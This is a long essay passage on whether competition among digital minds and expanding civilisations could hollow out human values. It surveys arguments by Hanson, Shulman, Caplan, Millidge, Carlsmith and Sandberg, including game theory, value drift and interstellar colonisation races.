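Alexander thinks small adjustments would be enough. Stimulant drugs already help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. Those drawbacks would hardly matter if workers were minds without bodies, because an employer could apply the effect to one region of the mind and reload the worker from a backup if something went wrong. Employers might also control their workers' reward centres, which produce pleasure and motivation. A worker altered in both ways might never think, or want to think, about anything except the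 task. Alexander sees little difference between such a world and one without people.

He compares it with what he calls the Ascended Economy, based on his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. In his example, a company that makes car batteries replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm and its chief executive with software. Each change raises profits. Later, automated banks replace the shareholders who wanted yachts, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials instead of cars that parents buy. In the end, algorithms lend and sell to one another, and output keeps growing although no one wants the batteries for anything outside the economy.

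In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) describes how employers might discover useful adjustments to uploads without understanding the brain. They could make thousands or millions of copies of one upload, try a different form of training or software change on each, keep the best performers and delete the rest. He expects most software changes to cause impairment or mental illness, but a few successes would be enough because they could be copied. If falling behind meant falling below subsistence, competitors might have to adopt a change that raised output even if it risked altering their values.

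Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Alexander underestimates how useful human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. Letting their minds wander helps people notice problems and opportunities they would miss while focused. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships, which matter at work too. Alexander has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, and Hanson doubts that drugs to suppress Alexander's other interests would make him more productive. He thinks there would be demand in an upload economy for many copies of Alexander "pretty much just as he is".

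Hanson makes a good case that the first uploads would keep much of their humanity, since reusing a working mind is easier than rebuilding it. But his argument covers only the habits that currently help people work, and Shulman's experiments would test each of those separately. A commenter on Hanson's reply similarly argued that if a modified upload did the same job with 10% less processing power, any company would switch to it, so research into such modifications would pay well. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances.

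### Coercion

Caplan objected that Hanson had the wrong people in mind. Employers who can copy anyone would choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. They might also threaten the copies with pain. Hanson had argued that pain must be a poor way to motivate skilled workers, since employers rarely use it today. Caplan answered that employers rarely use it because free workers would quit. In another post for Econlib (2016) a month later, he suggested that employers could give a few dozen copies of a worker life-or-death incentives to excel, then punish every other copy that fell short of what those had achieved.

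Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. He argued that creative or careful work needs other motives, and that uploads are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan replied in *The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that research on motivation covers workers who can leave. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not leave and feared for their lives, and they built a bomb quickly. Caplan conceded that slaves in Soviet and Nazi camps were mostly unproductive, but said the camps' main aim was to crush enemies.

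One weapons programme is weak evidence about a whole economy, as Caplan half admits when he calls it "just one example". His point about information is stronger. An owner who doesn't know what his slaves can do will set some quotas too high and destroy useful workers, which limits how much he can gain from terror. An owner of identical copies would know what they can do and could avoid this mistake. If Caplan is right, the happiness of today's most productive people is a poor guide to how uploads would feel, because those people are free to stop working.

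Caplan hopes the age of uploads comes, though he thinks it extremely unlikely. Biological humans would own nearly everything at the start and become fabulously rich, and he expects docile uploads to leave them in charge. He complains that Hanson assumes uploads are as human as anyone else and then hardly writes about the biological humans. Caplan's world would be very comfortable for its owners, but it could contain trillions of slaves if uploads are conscious.

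He adds that if uploads were as independent as Hanson supposes, the humans would not stay rich for long. About a hundred generations of uploads could pass in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the yearly chance would be about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and not a guarantee.

### Play and music as costly signals

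Some of these worries might be misplaced if competition preserves play, music and humour. Human ancestors already did many apparently useless things in the Pleistocene, so Bostrom can't explain such behaviour as a mismatch between people's dispositions and their current environment. One evolutionary explanation is costly signalling. Only a fit peacock can carry the burden of a large tail, so peahens can rely on the tail as evidence of fitness. Good jokes or lavish parties may be similar evidence of a person's intelligence or wealth. Future minds would also need to judge one another, and might keep art and play for that reason.

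Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would reproduce by copying. Second, advanced minds might have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. A bank deciding on a loan already relies more on account statements than on the applicant's watch, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly. Third, a costly signal need not be worth anything in itself, and Bostrom asks whether future signals would be more like the nightingale's song or the toad's croak. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed in potlatch ceremonies by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

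The point about mating is the weakest, since people also signal to allies, employers and rivals. Bostrom's own examples include states that build huge road systems or land people on the Moon to gain prestige. The auditing argument is harder to answer, because copying makes minds easy to know. An employer who has hired a thousand copies of someone doesn't need the next one to impress them. Hanson, who is more optimistic about uploads in general, also expects them to show off less than people do now, partly because they would be poorer and partly because they would know each other better. Costly signalling may well preserve some displays, but not necessarily the ones people value.

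### What diversity protects

A more general defence of competition comes from ecology. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in a talk at a San Diego workshop that December, asked whether human values could survive among trillions of competing AI systems. Millidge began with plankton, which are enormously varied even though they compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. Under those conditions, one might expect a single super-plankton to have displaced all the others.

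He gives several reasons. An organism that is already good at something usually gains less and less by getting better at it. Every organism has limited energy, and what it uses for speed it can't use for armour, which encourages specialisation. A new species also creates niches for others, such as parasites or predators. When one type becomes common, its rivals evolve to counter it, so its advantage shrinks as its numbers grow, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

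The hawk-dove game is a standard example of frequency-dependent selection. Two animals meet over a prize worth 2 units of fitness. Hawks fight for it, and the loser of a fight loses 4 units to injury. Doves never fight. Two doves get 1 unit each on average, and a dove that meets a hawk gets nothing. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, so each averages −1.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
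|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3*p* on average and a dove earns 1 − *p*. When hawks make up 10% of the population, they earn 1.7 to the doves' 0.9 and spread. At 90%, hawks mostly meet each other, so they earn −0.7 to the doves' 0.1 and decline. The two payoffs are equal when *p* is one half. Selection pushes the population toward that even mixture and eliminates neither type.

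So the more aggressive type doesn't always take over. Agents that threaten and seize may do well while they are few, then lose their advantage as they become common. But this depends on the payoffs. If an injury lowered an animal's payoff by 1 instead of 4, hawks would do better than doves however common they were, and the doves would die out. Even in the stable mixture, animals average 0.5, half of what each would get if all were doves.

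The game also shows why diversity may not protect what people value. Suppose some of the doves sing, and that singing lowers their payoff by 0.3 per encounter with no benefit. At any mixture of hawks and doves, a silent dove then gets 0.3 more than a singing one. Selection therefore replaces the singers with silent doves, and the population again settles at half hawks and half doves. Singing would last only if it brought benefits that made up for that loss, for instance if singers found better partners. Frequency-dependent selection preserves different ways of competing, but not traits that some competitors enjoy and that give them no advantage. Millidge's finite energy budgets also work against the singers, since a mind with limited energy has more reason to drop activities that don't help it compete.

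Alexander's 2014 essay contains an extreme example of variety without value. He imagines tiny, fast agents that act almost entirely on reflex and spread through space as a kind of economic soup. Different regions reward different activities, so the soup comes in many varieties that cooperate and compete. An outsider might take it for strange physics or an ecosystem. Alexander faintly hopes that patterns in the soup might begin to copy themselves and evolve into new minds, unaware of the economy they are made of. He says this half of the essay should have been a science fiction story.

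Besides his argument from diversity, Millidge argues that human values came from harsh competition. A group that cooperates can defeat individuals who fight each other. Affection and friendship hold such groups together, anger leads members to punish cheats, and play and curiosity help animals learn. He therefore thinks that competing AI systems might develop similar values.

Millidge says this would happen only under certain conditions. No agent can be far more powerful than all the others combined. Agents must have something to gain from each other, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. They also can't be clever enough to calculate each time whether cheating would benefit them. He thinks several of these conditions might not hold for advanced AI. If agents could read each other's code, deception might become impossible, and then many of the values that guard against it would have no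 use. Other agents might merge instead of trading.

Several people who commented on the transcript thought he had shown less than he claimed. One compared his AI societies with companies, which have reputations and keep agreements although nobody cares about them for their own sake, and said a world that contained only companies would be dead. Another distinguished valuing a friend from finding friendship useful. People drop useful habits as soon as circumstances change, as when someone switches to a better appointment calendar, and an agent that cooperates only because cooperation is useful would drop its friends in the same way. A defender of the talk conceded that competition doesn't systematically produce good things, but said that it can, and did in human evolution.

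Human evolution shows that competition can produce creatures who care about their friends for their own sake. But Millidge describes rules such as "never steal" as shortcuts for minds that lack the computing power to work out the consequences each time. Agents with more computing power might not need these shortcuts. They could keep cooperating for as long as it benefited them, perhaps forever, without caring about their partners.

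## Would it be a loss, or only a change of values?

A medieval monk who visited a modern European city would find most of the monasteries empty and most people not praying each day. By his standards, nearly everything that makes life worthwhile would be gone. The residents, who don't see a disaster, would tell him that values have changed, that some of the changes were improvements, and that he didn't understand their world well enough to judge it. Our descendants might say the same to us. If they give up music and friendship, don't miss them, and know far more than we do, then a whimper may be just another change in values that an older generation would have disliked.

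Hanson has defended this objection for years. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he argued that future people were never going to share our values, with or without artificial intelligence. Humans can adapt to very different cultures, and over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fifty-fold in the next century or so. He also thinks most people would have voted against most of the changes in history if they had understood what was coming. On this view, the progress we are glad of happened partly because our ancestors didn't foresee it.

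Hanson (2025) returned to the point in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Hanson paraphrases them, nobody can tell from a mind's training what it will want later, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like artificial sweeteners. They also hold that joyful minds are rare among possible minds, so future AIs will probably embody little value. Hanson objected that this reasoning applies to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones, so anyone who accepts it should also fear their own distant grandchildren.

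Hardly anyone today wishes that the ancient Greeks had fixed everyone's values for good, which seems to support Hanson. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies, in an essay from his 2024 series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, that nearly everyone is glad that history produced people with their own values. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad that history had produced them. Our approval of our own values is therefore poor evidence that they are an improvement on Greek ones, and the same would be true of our descendants' approval of theirs.

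### Is the fitter type better?

Some people may accept the loss because they think that whatever survives deserves to. Bostrom doubts many would say so openly, but suspects that related ideas, such as deference to a "natural order", influence people who wouldn't. He asks them to imagine a plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call the outcome good.

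Fitness also depends on the environment, which for people includes laws. Suppose a government taxes uploads who buy their mental functions from outside suppliers and subsidises those who keep a whole mind. If the tax is high enough, whole minds are the fitter type until the government repeals it. But the tax rate can't determine whether a whole mind has a life worth living. Assadi argues more generally that selective fitness and moral desirability are different properties. They may well be correlated, since competition produced much of what is good in the present world, but he finds it strange to assume without argument that the correlation is perfect.

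A better argument for fitness is that values need living beings to hold them. A community that loves music but leaves no successors does nothing for music after its last member dies. This gives anyone who cares about the far future a reason to prefer values that can last. But it shows only that lasting is necessary, not that it is enough, because a bare desire to expand would also last.

Hanson no longer treats every change of values as harmless. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a post on the blog *Nothing Human*, describes how his writing became darker over the last few years after a long period of optimism, and quotes him as saying "I can't stay loyal to my culture, including its key norms and status markers." He worries about drift, a change in a culture's norms that no pressure to survive corrects. In October 2026 he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people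 find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. Another of his posts that month is titled *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*. Bostrom worries that selection will come to govern what people value, while Hanson now has nearly the opposite fear, that it has stopped doing so.

### Can people today judge posthuman values?

The monk's hosts made a different claim when they told him he didn't understand their world. The philosopher David Roden, in *Posthuman Life* (2014), argued that we may be unable to evaluate posthumans before any exist. To learn what they are like, we might have to make some or become posthuman ourselves.

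This has some merit. An alien who watched Earth through a telescope might conclude that humans are machines for making more humans, and it would have missed nearly everything that matters about them. We could make the same mistake about posthumans whose inner lives we can't recognise. But while this makes it harder to tell whether a particular future would fit Bostrom's description, we can still judge a future that does. If nobody in a world is conscious, nobody in it enjoys anything, however little we understand about how that world works.

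Predicting what posthumans will value is also different from judging it. Hanson suspects that we can learn something about what a mind will want from how it was selected or trained. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's post, argued that even the taste for sweeteners was predictable, because animals evolve imprecise detectors for useful things such as sugar, and something new that resembles sugar will set them off. Erich Grunewald replied that this works for simple cases, but that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism from natural selection. If Grunewald is right, we can't list our descendants' values in advance, but we could still recognise some of them as good or bad if someone described them to us, as most people can with monasticism.

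Someone who can't judge posthuman values at all also has no reason to favour letting competition run its course, because they have no more reason to expect a good outcome than a bad one. If the change were irreversible, they would have a reason to delay it until they knew more.

### Change by reflection and change by selection

Most people who worry about whimpers accept that values should change, but they care how the change comes about. Bostrom says that a society which banned all experiment and reorganisation to keep its values fixed would be a "fossilized world" and undesirable in itself.

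In two hypothetical cities of uploads, 1% of each city's founders don't mind being deleted at the end of a job, as long as another copy of them carries on. The other 99% are horrified by the idea. Two centuries later, almost everybody in both cities shares the view of the 1%.

In the first city, people stopped fearing deletion through argument. Those who feared it had to explain exactly what the deleted copy loses, while those who didn't had to deal with awkward cases, such as a copy who has fallen in love since the morning. Some on each side tried living as the others did. Nearly everyone eventually concluded that the fear had rested on a mistake about what a person is.

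In the second city, nobody changed their mind. The 1% took short jobs that the others refused, so employers paid for more copies of them. After their numbers had doubled fourteen times relative to everyone else's, they made up more than 99% of the population.

An opinion poll would give the same result in both cities but mean different things. In the first, it is some evidence that deletion does no harm, because people accepted the idea after hearing the best objections to it. In the second, it shows only that people with this opinion get more copies, which would be true even if deletion were the worst thing that could happen to anyone. Nobody there answered the objections, and the people who held them were eventually outnumbered. A founder who read the first city's whole history might well come to share its view, but she would find no reason to change her mind in the history of the second.

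Carlsmith applies a test of this kind to the Greeks, asking whether they would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made our values more Greek. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. If he would have agreed that slavery is wrong once someone explained why, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't easily use this defence of past changes, because he denies that they came mainly from reasoning. He attributes them to competition, accident, and economic and technological change. Carlsmith thinks this is a problem for Hanson. If the Greeks would have been horrified by our values even after full reflection, and we follow their example by letting our descendants' values change in whatever way they do, we should expect to be horrified by theirs, even after full reflection. Carlsmith doesn't see why that would be good.

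He also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. In a related post from October 2026, *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, Hanson begins by imagining elites from 1700 who receive today's technology, wealth and economic options and learn new facts. If they would soon live and think much as we do, we have less moral insight to be proud of than we suppose. But it would also mean that their deeper values were never very far from ours, so the past would be a poor guide to a future in which selection changes those values too.

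Real changes in values usually have several causes. In the United States, abolitionists argued against slavery for decades, but a war ended it, and the side with more people and factories won. Most people are confident that abolition was right because the arguments for it are good, regardless of which side was stronger. We can check posthuman values the same way, by asking what reasons their holders could give to someone who doesn't yet share them.

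The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further than most in welcoming change. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* proposes that people hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values shift as they reflect, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. The result might be a world whose values few people now hold, but unlike in a whimper, those values would have come from reasoning rather than reproductive success.

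It may be hard to tell from the inside whether a change of values is a loss. Bostrom suggests that uploads who alter themselves could make a safety pact, giving trusted agents, perhaps unaltered copies of themselves, the power to reverse any alteration the uploads would not have approved of beforehand. This would reverse much of what competition might do to a mind. But the same rule might have kept Aristotle in favour of slavery, since he would not have approved of the change before he heard the arguments. The agents could avoid this problem by asking what the original would approve of after hearing the arguments, but they would then have to decide what counts as an argument and what counts as manipulation. Carlsmith concedes that facts alone may not settle which ways of changing one's values are rational.

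Another complaint is that influencing what later people will value is tyrannical. Hanson has compared it to brainwashing. Carlsmith answers with a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder to another button, which instead creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about exerting this much control over who comes to exist, and thinks that people who worry about AI should too.

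### What is lost depends on what is valuable

A hedonist holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. On this view, friendship and music matter only for how they make people feel. A future of delighted workers who do nothing but work would be no loss to a hedonist, and it would be a gain if they were happier than we are. A future without consciousness would have no value, and a future of miserable workers would be worse still.

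A hedonist therefore needs to know whether competition would produce minds that feel good. Hanson thinks joy and happiness are probably common among possible minds. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mechanical mind could feel joy if its makers carefully built it to, but they don't expect this to happen by itself. Neither side has much evidence, because humans and other animals are the only minds anyone has been able to check, and they share an evolutionary history.

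On Yudkowsky's view of value, loss is much more likely. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he argued that human values have many parts and that losing even one of them could ruin the future. In his best-known example, a mind has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. Yudkowsky allows that values can improve, but he thinks that improvement needs a standard and that the only one we have is in human minds. Changes in values that come from selection are not guided by that standard.

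The boredom example fits a machine takeover better than a whimper because it assumes that one mind controls everything and pushes a slightly wrong goal to its extreme. A million competing societies without boredom would probably repeat themselves in a million different ways, which would be poor, but not quite as bad. Like Yudkowsky's machine, though, competition optimizes strongly for something other than what people value, so it tends to eliminate whatever uses resources without giving a competitive advantage.

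Hanson's reply that such arguments prove too much also has some force. People already differ in how much they care about novelty, privacy, family or God. If every small difference in values destroyed nearly all the worth of a future, each person would have to regard a future run by their neighbours as almost worthless, and hardly anyone does. Losing some of the things people value may destroy most of a future's worth, while losing others may reduce it only a little, and competition could remove either kind.

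A moral realist thinks some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes about them. Assadi describes a hopeful version of this view. If moral facts can be investigated as physical facts can, future people may come to know them as well as they will know physics, and their values will converge on the truth. He adds that values might converge even without such facts, if everyone who thought their values through carefully enough reached the same result. But different people might reach different results, or there might be no single correct way to think values through.

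Comparing moral knowledge to physics is less reassuring when posthumans have to compete. Competition rewards true beliefs about physics, because a company that gets its physics wrong builds bridges that fall down. It much less clearly punishes false beliefs about what makes life worth living, and may reward them. Even if posthumans discovered the moral truth, those who acted on it might fall behind those who ignored it. A moral realist can therefore expect moral knowledge to grow in a world with time to reflect, and still fear a world in which posthumans can reflect only as far as it helps them compete.

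Someone who believes there are no moral facts can also want to avoid a whimper. If they care whether there is friendship in the year 10,000, they have a reason to protect it.

### How much must be lost?

In 2002 Bostrom left open whether a merely shrinking share counts as a whimper, but by 2004 he was calling it a disaster because of the lost opportunity. Similarly, Assadi counts competition as an existential risk if it leaves the future dramatically short of the best that was possible, even if much of value remains.

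That standard may be easier to meet than it sounds. In *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a future can look wonderful by ordinary standards and still miss most of the value it could have had. A rich, free and peaceful civilisation might mistreat its digital minds, for example, or make poor use of most of the resources in space. If we treat a future's value as the product of ten factors, a future that scores 80% on each achieves only about 11% of the best possible value (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

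If this is right, nearly every future is "dramatically short of the best", including those with no harmful competition. Suppose the best possible future has a value of 100, an ordinary good one 11, and one hollowed out by competition 1. Both of the last two fall far short of the best, but competition accounts for only 10 of the 99 points missing from the hollow future, because the ordinary future is missing the other 89 too. To measure the harm competition does, we have to compare the hollow future with what would probably have happened otherwise.

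The answer also depends on how value grows with resources. Take a galaxy of a hundred billion star systems in which a thousand contain flourishing societies and mindless industry uses the rest. If value is proportional to resources, that galaxy has one hundred-millionth of the value it could have had, and losing the rest was an existential catastrophe. If each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, the thousand systems already provide 3/11 of the possible value, or about 27%. Someone who thinks that value has a ceiling, and that a thousand flourishing systems come close to it, may see no catastrophe.

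The loss also has to be permanent. A society that has given up music but could take it up again without being outcompeted has not yet suffered a whimper. In the first city, someone could find a flaw in the reasoning about deletion, and the citizens could change their minds back. In the second, anyone who came to fear deletion would lose work to people who didn't, so it would be hard for even a good argument to spread.

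## Could those who want good lives keep pace with those who only expand?

Competition could do its most lasting damage in the unclaimed space beyond Earth, where whoever reaches a galaxy first might keep it for billions of years. Some competitors may be "locusts", agents that use all their resources to expand. People who want to live well would then have to keep pace with them or lose nearly all of that space.

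Hanson (1998) built the model behind this worry in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but the model applies to any civilisation that spreads from star to star, including our descendants.

### Hanson's colonisation race

In the model, colonists launch seeds, spacecraft that carry whatever it takes to start a colony. A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star, and starts a colony, which grows until it can launch its own seeds. Nobody owns an oasis until a seed lands on it, and then it belongs to whoever landed first. Hanson thought property rights in empty oases would be especially hard to enforce against seeds flying at a large fraction of the speed of light.

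He also assumed that colonists differ in what they want, that they pass their preferences on, and that each colony acts independently. He further assumed that technology has stopped improving, that oases are all alike, and that no other civilisation gets in the way for a very long time. Under these conditions, slower colonists drop back, and those at the front of the wave will be the ones who can sustain the highest average speed, counting the time they spend at each oasis as well as in flight.

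Hanson's main equation gives the number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next oases:

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

Here *R* is the amount of resources the colony has gathered by launch, and it grows the longer the colony stays. *C* is the amount needed for one seed, and it is higher for fast or tough seeds. *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight, and it rises with distance. The leading colonists choose how long to stay, how far and fast to send their seeds, and how tough to make them, so that they cover as much distance per year as they can while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

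At the leading edge *G* is exactly 1, meaning that a colony has one successor on average, however many seeds it launches. If a colony could expect two of its seeds to survive, it could launch them a little earlier or aim them a little farther and still replace itself, and colonies that did so would pull ahead. Colonists therefore use every surplus to expand faster.

Suppose a colony at the leading edge has enough resources to launch 1,000 seeds, of which one survives on average. A second colony with the same resources uses a tenth of them to live well and launches 900 seeds, so it can expect 0.9 successors. If all its descendants do the same, after fifty generations the leading edge will have about half a percent as many of them as it would if they had put everything into seeds. They could make up the difference by staying longer at each oasis, but then they would fall behind the leading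 edge.

Colonists behind the leading edge often find their target oases already taken. For them, Hanson sets the value of landing at an oasis equal to *G*, times the chance that the next oasis is free, times the value of landing at that next one. In this formula, an oasis has value only through the colonies that can later come from it, and no term represents living there.

In the model, halving the rate at which seeds are lost in flight reduces the number needed to its square root, so a million improved seeds are as effective as a trillion of the old ones. Colonists don't discount returns on investment for delay if those returns keep up with the wave of colonization, but they do discount returns that fall behind it.

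Hanson compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists would use up whatever supports fast growth. They might ignore starlight, gas clouds and most of the mass of stars, because large engineering projects take too long to yield benefits. So even in Hanson's model, slower settlers could live on what remains. He admits that he hardly considered such settlers, and that he left out property rights, other kinds of coordination, and drift in colonists' preferences. But slower settlers might reach much less space. A second wave moving at 79% of the speed of the first would reach about half the volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

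### The price of speed

How much the race would waste depends on how much more energy colonists need to go slightly faster. The kinetic energy of a probe of mass *m* is (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), *v* is its speed and *c* is the speed of light. Its rest energy, *mc*², is the energy that converting all its mass would release.

| Speed (% of light speed) | Kinetic energy per unit of rest energy | Time to travel 1,000 light-years |
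|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 2,000 years |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1,111 years |
| 99% | 6.1 | 1,010 years |
| 99.9% | 21.4 | 1,001 years |
| 99.99% | 69.7 | 1,000.1 years |

A probe needs 3.5 times as much energy to reach 99.9% of light speed as to reach 99%, and it arrives nine years sooner on a journey of about a thousand years. Reaching 99.99% takes more than three times as much energy as reaching 99.9% and saves less than one more year.

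A probe also has to stop when it gets there. Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives a formula for the fuel that a probe with a perfect engine would need for braking. At 99% of light speed, colonists would have to launch about 14 kilograms for every kilogram that arrives, and at 99.9% about 45. With the braking fuel included, the faster probe takes eleven times as much energy per kilogram delivered. (Probes sent to very distant galaxies might need much less fuel, because the expansion of the universe slows them down relative to their surroundings.)

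Colonists could waste enormous amounts of resources on expansion. *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that individual colonists following their own incentives would burn the universe's resources as rocket fuel.

Sandberg reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Beyond a certain speed, extra energy helps little because the probe would not survive. At 94% of light speed, the thin gas between the stars would deliver about 150 kilowatts per square metre to the front of a probe, and hitting a grain of dust would cause an explosion. Colonists could add shielding and fuel, but they could collect these from a fairly small region, since a region with twice the radius contains eight times the resources. Sandberg concluded that powering the expansion would take a very small part of the resources it reached. He made exceptions for journeys so dangerous that colonists would have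 to send huge numbers of probes for one to have a chance, and for rivals who are already at the speed limit and launch extra probes as "lottery tickets".

The number of stops matters too. Hanson's wave passes through many generations of colonies, which gives selection plenty of time to work. But Armstrong and Sandberg argued in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that a civilisation could send self-replicating probes directly to very distant galaxies, using few resources by astronomical standards. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) treats the feasibility of this as established and discusses what the probes should do when they arrive. With so few generations, selection would have little opportunity to change what colonists want, though Armstrong and Sandberg didn't design their scheme for the highest possible speed.

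### Shulman's Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman replied to Hanson in 2012 with a story about two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can do what the Locusts do until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start using their resources to create the lives they value.

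The only extra thing the Eudaimonians' probes must carry is the instruction to create good lives. Any probe needs an artificial intelligence, star maps and a large technical library, so the instruction might add a billionth to the data on board, and the data might be a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman supposed that this would slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, a delay of about four days.

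If the first civilisation to reach a galaxy takes all of it, a four-day lag changes the winner only where the two civilisations' distances from the galaxy differ by less than about 0.01 light-years. In one of Shulman's examples, they start 10 light-years apart, so each is nearer to half of the distant galaxies, usually by several light-years. The Eudaimonians would then be first to about 49.95% of the most distant galaxies instead of 50%. Shulman adds that accidents, such as collisions with meteorites, would matter far more than the lag.

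In an endless universe the Locusts would still win. The Eudaimonians' lag would grow to 10 light-years after 10 trillion light-years of travel, and beyond that distance the Locusts would be first everywhere. But the universe is expanding, and galaxies that are far enough away recede too fast for any probe to reach. Sandberg puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years, where the Eudaimonians would be only about 0.015 light-years behind. The figure of a trillionth is a guess, but the true figure could be several hundred times higher before the Eudaimonians lost all of the farthest galaxies.

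The Eudaimonians would also waste less than those who only expand. At first both sides would take star systems apart to speed up their frontier, since this would gain them more resources than it used. As unclaimed galaxies became scarce, the same effort would gain less, and the Eudaimonians would stop because they would have no reason to use up the last galaxies they reached. Shulman notes that an even split without waste could be half as good as having everything, which is far better than a whimper.

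### Patience

One commenter on Shulman's post agreed with him but said the plan would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

In the example with a separation of 10 light-years, the Eudaimonians would lose all the most distant galaxies if they stopped to enjoy themselves for a total of ten years during a journey of billions of years, unless accidents also delayed the Locusts.

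In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson described a less demanding way to keep pace. Colonists at the frontier would still put almost everything into speed, but could occasionally leave a few settlers behind with a tiny part of a colony's capital. Selection would work against this only weakly. The settlers could develop their oasis and fill the empty ones nearby. Most of the colonised universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier, so its character would depend mainly on the people who had stayed there.

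That helps the Eudaimonians, because some could settle in one place and live well while their relatives kept expanding. But it helps other lineages just as much. Hanson expects the habits of those who stay behind to be somewhat arbitrary, so settled space could be full of people with good lives or of something else. He claimed only that his assumptions had at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He also thought frontier colonists could find value and happiness in their hard lives.

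The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that selection favours patience, because patient investors end up richer and people who care about the distant future have more reason to gather influence over it. Brian Tomasik quotes this argument in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013). He agrees that altruists who plan far ahead may survive, but doubts that patience gives them an advantage over anyone else. Rich egoists who expect to live for billions of years have just as much reason to plan ahead, and companies and armies already do. He therefore expects altruism to remain a minority value.

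He also thinks competition could remove much of today's altruism, since a good deal of it comes from emotions rather than strategy. Someone who gives money to a beggar, for example, is not following Shulman's plan. Competition would favour altruists who can put off helping anyone for billions of years, and it is hard to know how closely their idea of a good life would resemble ours.

### Faithful copying and defence

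Shulman's plan works only if the last probe has the same goals as the first. He pointed out that computers can compare several copies of a file and correct errors, so harmful mutations should be far rarer than in animals. A commenter worried that a few mutants might still give up the goal of happiness, spread slightly faster and take over the frontier. Tomasik noted that human values have changed a great deal even where selection on them was weak. A year later, in *How Likely Is a Far-Future Utopia?* (2014), he listed the difficulty of keeping benevolent goals over cosmic timescales as an obstacle to a good future.

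The same commenter asked why anyone would pay to send happiness to other galaxies when plain replicators are easier to build. Shulman answered that launching the first seeds would take a huge effort and that Locusts are hardly an exciting cause. Supporters would more readily pay for probes that sent back knowledge or created something they valued. If he is right, Locusts might be rare at the start, and error correction would help keep them rare.

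The Eudaimonians must also be able to hold what they settle. Hanson's 2008 paper assumes that they can, because sending an invasion force between stars takes far more resources than it could gain from even a moderately developed oasis. Sandberg adds that defenders could make invasion not worthwhile by destroying their own resources before an invader got them. Neither argument covers attackers who only want to destroy, because Hanson allows that long-range weapons might take few resources, and Sandberg's threat works only against invaders who want to capture something.

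Opinions differ on how dangerous space would be. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, rejects his "Hobbesian" picture of colonisation as largely flawed. In a recent online discussion of locusts, one participant gave about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage. But he granted that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets, in which case defence would take a lot of resources.

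A small risk of attack could do the Eudaimonians great harm, because it might force them to use their resources quickly. Computation needs less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic estimated that a joule could eventually power up to 10³⁰ times as much computation as it does today. If so, digital Eudaimonians would want to store their energy for an extremely long time. Shulman conceded that the need for defence might rule out such plans, but said that they could at least use their resources quickly. If the estimate is right, though, they would then get only a minute fraction of the life those resources could have supported, even if they had won the race to expand.

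### Copying a rival's strategy

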